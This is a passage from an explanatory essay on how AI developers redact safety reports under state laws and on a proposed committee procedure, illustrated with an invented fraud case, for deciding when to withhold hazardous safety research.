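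A reviewer could discourage abuse by checking a random sample of redactions. In a hypothetical report with 40 redactions, 6 of them unjustified, a reviewer who checks 10 at random has about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the six. The reviewer also has to recognise a bad redaction and be free to report it. An auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to see the full text, but the developer can redact the auditor's report, possibly including any complaint about redactions. The law could prevent this by requiring the auditor to publish a short opinion on the redactions and barring the developer from editing it.

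Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill may also get less access next time if they criticise its redactions, and the developers in Illinois can hire a different auditor. In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues propose showing the full version to several groups with different interests. This would reduce the pressure on reviewers, since a company would find it harder to punish all of them, but it would also increase the chance of a leak.

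Enforcement has had little time to develop. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the audits in Illinois are more than a year away. In California, only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York will allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

In an early dispute over California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. An outsider could hardly have done so if the relevant passages had been redacted.

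California protects employees who work on AI risks if they report a suspected violation of the law to the attorney general. An unnecessary redaction would presumably count as a violation. New York's act has no such protection, according to Morrison Foerster.

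## A proposed review procedure for withholding safety research

American state laws let AI developers black out parts of their safety reports but provide no method for deciding which parts. Researchers not covered by those laws have even less guidance, though a few organisations, such as Conjecture, have written internal rules. In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a procedure that any laboratory, university or journal could adopt. It is part of a wider code of practice in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, whose eight principles include reporting failed experiments and having independent teams try to break important results. Under the procedure, teams publish by default and must justify any exception to a committee.

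### Four levels of disclosure

| Level | What the team releases |
|---|---|
| Public (L0) | Code, tests and overall results, and data as far as the law allows |
| Public with redactions (L1) | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details; the team logs its reasons |
| Controlled access (L2) | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who accept agreed terms |
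| Delayed release (L3) | A notice that the material exists and why it is private; the material follows once the risk has fallen |

Navaie compares this with medicine. Drug companies keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial plans and side effects, so outsiders can judge the evidence without being able to make the drug.

A team could combine controlled access, which limits who sees the material, with delayed release, which limits when they see it. At every level the team has to admit that it is withholding something, so no level would fit Conjecture's secret projects or a finding so simple that announcing its existence gives it away.

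### Who decides, and how others can object

The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert on the subject. A company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. It must still name an external reviewer if the study claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If anyone will use the study to justify a model release or a government decision, the case goes to a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that approve medical experiments.

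For each restriction, the committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

- the threat model, meaning who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger
- the disclosure level
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The form stays private, but the committee publishes a log entry with the disclosure level, the review date, the general kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Elsewhere in the paper, Navaie adds to the entry the reason for the restriction and who can get access.

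Anyone can appeal through a public channel by arguing that the restriction is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision. Because the signatories are named, critics know whom to challenge, and members have their reputations to consider.

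### A worked decision about fraud

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A university team is studying how AI could change organised fraud. Large frauds usually need many accomplices, who have to be paid and sometimes talk to the police. The team finds that AI systems already on sale could do most of the accomplices' work in one kind of fraud, so a handful of people could run an operation that used to take a hundred. The team has tested this only in a simulation with imaginary customers.

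The team wants to warn the firms at risk, but its files contain the instructions it gave the AI systems and the full sequence of steps. The lead researcher sets up a committee with a safety reviewer from another university and a retired fraud investigator. On 1 March 2027 they complete the form.

| Part of the form | The committee's entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Five to ten people with ordinary computer skills and some experience of fraud could use AI in place of accomplices and reach thousands of victims a month. |
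| Plausibility and harm | The simulation worked but left out some defences that real firms have. If the team says nothing, there is a 10% chance that a group will use the route within six months, with losses of about £50 million. |
| Mitigation | Redaction can remove the instructions and the order of the steps without weakening the warning. The firms at risk can add a check, which will take them about four months. |
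| Disclosure level | Controlled access (L2) for the instructions, the detailed method and the test records. The team publishes the paper without them. |
| Re-evaluation | 1 September 2027, or earlier if the firms finish the repair, another team publishes the route, or the police find criminals using it. |

The committee chose this level by comparing three options.

| Option | Chance of use within six months | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
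|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10% | £50 million | £5 million |
| Publish the warning and give vetted firms the details | 12% | £20 million | £2.4 million |
| Publish everything | 30% | £20 million | £6 million |

The warning makes the fraud slightly more likely, because criminals learn from it that such a route exists, but prepared firms lose less. Silence would be better only if the warning raised the chance of the fraud above 25%. A committee can more easily debate whether that is plausible than whether the work is "too dangerous".

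In the public log entry, the team would state that it is keeping AI instructions, a detailed method and test records under controlled access because of a risk of financial crime. The entry would include the review date, the three names and an address for access requests.

The committee's choice is close to what specialists recommend. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Participants favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. In the fraud case, it is more useful for a firm to know that AI can replace accomplices than to know the success rate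 of each step in a simulation.

The workshop's participants generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update, because a fixed timetable alone can be too slow when things change quickly and wasteful when they don't. The fraud committee therefore lists events as well as a date. Jackson and colleagues also want the people who maintain a risk model to record each assumption with the evidence for it. The four-month repair time should be recorded this way, because the review date depends on it and the firms can say whether it is realistic.

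### What the pilot and the audit measured

Navaie supports the wider code with two small studies. In the first, a pilot, he checked ten alignment papers for signs of five good practices. Nine papers discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%, so the practice is probably uncommon, although ten papers is a tiny sample and nobody else checked his coding. Timing may also partly explain the zero, since other teams usually replicate a result after it appears and a new paper can seldom cite a replication. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

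The other study was an audit of eight influential papers, chosen for breadth. Coders gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the code's eight principles. A second person also scored three of the papers, which produced 24 pairs of scores, and about 20 of the pairs matched. To allow for lucky matches, Navaie used a statistic called weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

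κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means the coders agreed no better than chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. The result was 0.79, so they disagreed about a fifth as much as chance would predict. That is good agreement, but it is based on only three papers.

Both studies measured what authors write in their papers, and neither included any decisions by an infohazard committee. The kappa figure suggests that two people can apply the scoring rules in the same way. They could agree that a team had documented its restriction even if the restriction was foolish. A paper can earn full marks for transparency by stating what is withheld and why, what safeguards are in place, how to request access, and when the restriction will be reconsidered.

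Testing whether the procedure improves decisions would require comparing them with the decisions researchers make without it. One easy test would be to give the same invented cases to several committees and to researchers working alone. If the committees disagreed with one another as often as the individuals did, the extra work would be hard to justify. Navaie plans four further stages of testing for the code. In the last, a journal, funder or laboratory would adopt it for some projects so that he could compare them with others. None of the stages focuses on infohazard decisions, and he describes the code as "not a validated intervention".

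### Delay and cost

Navaie acknowledges that reviews take time to coordinate but doesn't estimate how much. If each of three members spends two days on a case, a hundred cases a year would take 600 days of expert time, or nearly three full-time jobs. Suitable people are also scarce. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe noted that few experts know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing.

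A similar proposal, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), would have a leading machine learning conference review sensitive evidence in confidence. It would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle, because the conference lacks the secure facilities and legal agreements for more. It would also let a single specialist review less hazardous material and save the full panel of five to seven for subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Navaie's procedure needs a similar short route for less hazardous material. It varies the committee according to how others will rely on a claim, which is a poor guide to danger, since an exploratory essay could contain a more harmful idea than a report written to justify a product launch.

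The procedure has a review date but no deadline for the first decision. While the committee deliberates, the material stays private with no log entry, and the people at risk may not know about it. Microsoft's Paraphrase team warned the DNA-screening companies long before it decided what to publish. The fraud team should likewise be able to warn the affected firms privately on the day it finds the problem, before the committee decides what to publish.

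The procedure also requires paperwork only from people who want to withhold something. A team that publishes everything needs no committee review, so the procedure doesn't stop careless researchers and gives busy ones a small reason to publish too much. It works this way because its purpose is to prevent needless secrecy. A journal concerned about dangerous publications would also have to screen submissions from teams that withhold nothing.

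A laboratory that adopts the whole code alone takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. To address this, Navaie would have conferences, funders and regulators require the code. He suggests that funders reserve 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. That would pay for checking results but not for the committees. An independent researcher with no budget and few contacts would struggle to find two qualified reviewers, so Navaie also wants support for people with fewer resources.

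### Whether a log entry draws attention

A log entry is a small attention hazard, because an adversary who reads it learns that somebody has found something worth hiding. This adds little risk in the fraud case, where the team publishes a warning anyway, but it matters more when the team publishes nothing else. A log covering the whole field would also be useful to a thief or a blackmailer, because it would list many dangerous findings in one place, with the names of people who have seen the details.

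Vague entries reduce this danger but give honest readers less information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how much evaluators should publish about their reviews of AI developers, warns that stating only that a review took place provides "very limited accountability". Navaie's log provides more because it includes names and a date, so outsiders can see whether the committee missed its own review and whether its members work for the author. They can't judge the reasoning, because the threat model is in the private form. A critic may appeal on the ground that the threat model doesn't support the restriction, but must do so without reading it.

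A committee could publish a cryptographic hash of the completed form, as Anthropic did with its reports of software flaws, so that it couldn't secretly change its reasons later. In an appeal, the new committee could also read the original form and publish a short opinion on whether the reasons were adequate.

### How independent the reviewers are

The lead researcher sits on the committee that judges her own request. She knows the work best, but she may want to publish to advance her career, or to withhold the result because it is embarrassing. The safety reviewer only has to be unaffiliated with the study, so a colleague from the same department might qualify. Navaie doesn't specify who chooses the members.

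The outside expert can also have a conflict of interest. The fraud committee picked a retired investigator, but most people who understand the weakness work for the firms that have it, and those firms may prefer that customers never hear of it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose stricter rules. Their panel would consist of unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes. Members would serve three-year terms and step aside from any case involving someone they had worked with in the past five years. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the companies under review. The workshop participants added that an organisation that has provided services to a developer should not later audit it. Rules this strict would be hard to apply to every small restriction, but a named reviewer from another institution seems a reasonable minimum.

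Navaie also leaves open what happens when the members disagree. Suppose each of three members independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a case. If one vote is enough to withhold, the committee will withhold about 49% of harmless results, and if withholding takes all three votes, it will release about 49% of dangerous ones. Under majority voting, both error rates are about 10%. A majority is therefore a sensible default, though a committee might accept more needless secrecy when releasing a dangerous result could kill many people.

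Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a rule that would reduce the incentive for unnecessary secrecy. If a company won't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, its paper can mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This works well for reassuring claims, because it makes companies show somebody the evidence before relying on it, but it would work badly for warnings. Firms would still benefit from knowing that a danger exists, even if the fraud team couldn't find a panel it trusted with its files.

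### When another team publishes first

Suppose another team publishes the same fraud route in June 2027. The committee listed this event on its form, so it meets at once instead of waiting until September. If the new paper contains only the general idea, the committee should keep the withheld instructions private, because they would still save a criminal a good deal of work. If the paper contains the whole method, the restriction protects almost nobody, and the first team should at least publish what it knows about defences.

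The first team has also lost the credit for its discovery. Researchers who fear this have a reason to publish early, and a committee that asks them to wait is asking them to risk losing credit. If someone else kept a dated hash of the unpublished paper, the team could later prove that it had the result in March. Navaie already wants researchers to publish hashes of released files so that others can detect changes, and they could also publish hashes of the files they withhold.

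None of this restrains the other team, which may never have heard of the committee, so the unilateralist's curse still applies. A public log could help if two teams recognised the same finding in it and agreed on a joint decision, but an entry specific enough for them to recognise would also be more useful to a criminal. A trusted registrar who could read the private forms might put the teams in touch instead.

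### A lighter rule for research on AI consciousness

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, propose a much simpler rule for organisations whose work might lead to conscious AI. These organisations would share what they learn by default and give sensitive details only to vetted experts and the authorities, without having to fill in a five-part form or publicly log each restriction. Butlin and Lappas fear that the wrong people could use knowledge of how to build conscious systems to create them in large numbers and cause them to suffer.

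In the fraud case, the lighter rule would lead to almost the same result. The team would publish its warning and give the details to the police and to fraud specialists at the firms, and it could do so within days. But the team would have no duty to record its reasons or set a review date. If the firms finished their repairs in July, the files might stay private only because nobody remembered to review them.

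The lighter rule also leaves more to the judgement of whoever holds the information. That seems acceptable for a university team that gains little by hiding a fraud risk, but less so for a company that withholds test results about its own product. Butlin and Lappas see a role for outside experts and independent auditors, and they recognise the limits of voluntary commitments. At least one organisation concerned with conscious machines has taken up their principles, according to PRISM's *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. The rule is short enough to adopt easily, and a small team could keep the most useful parts of Navaie's form by recording a reason and a review date for each thing it withholds.
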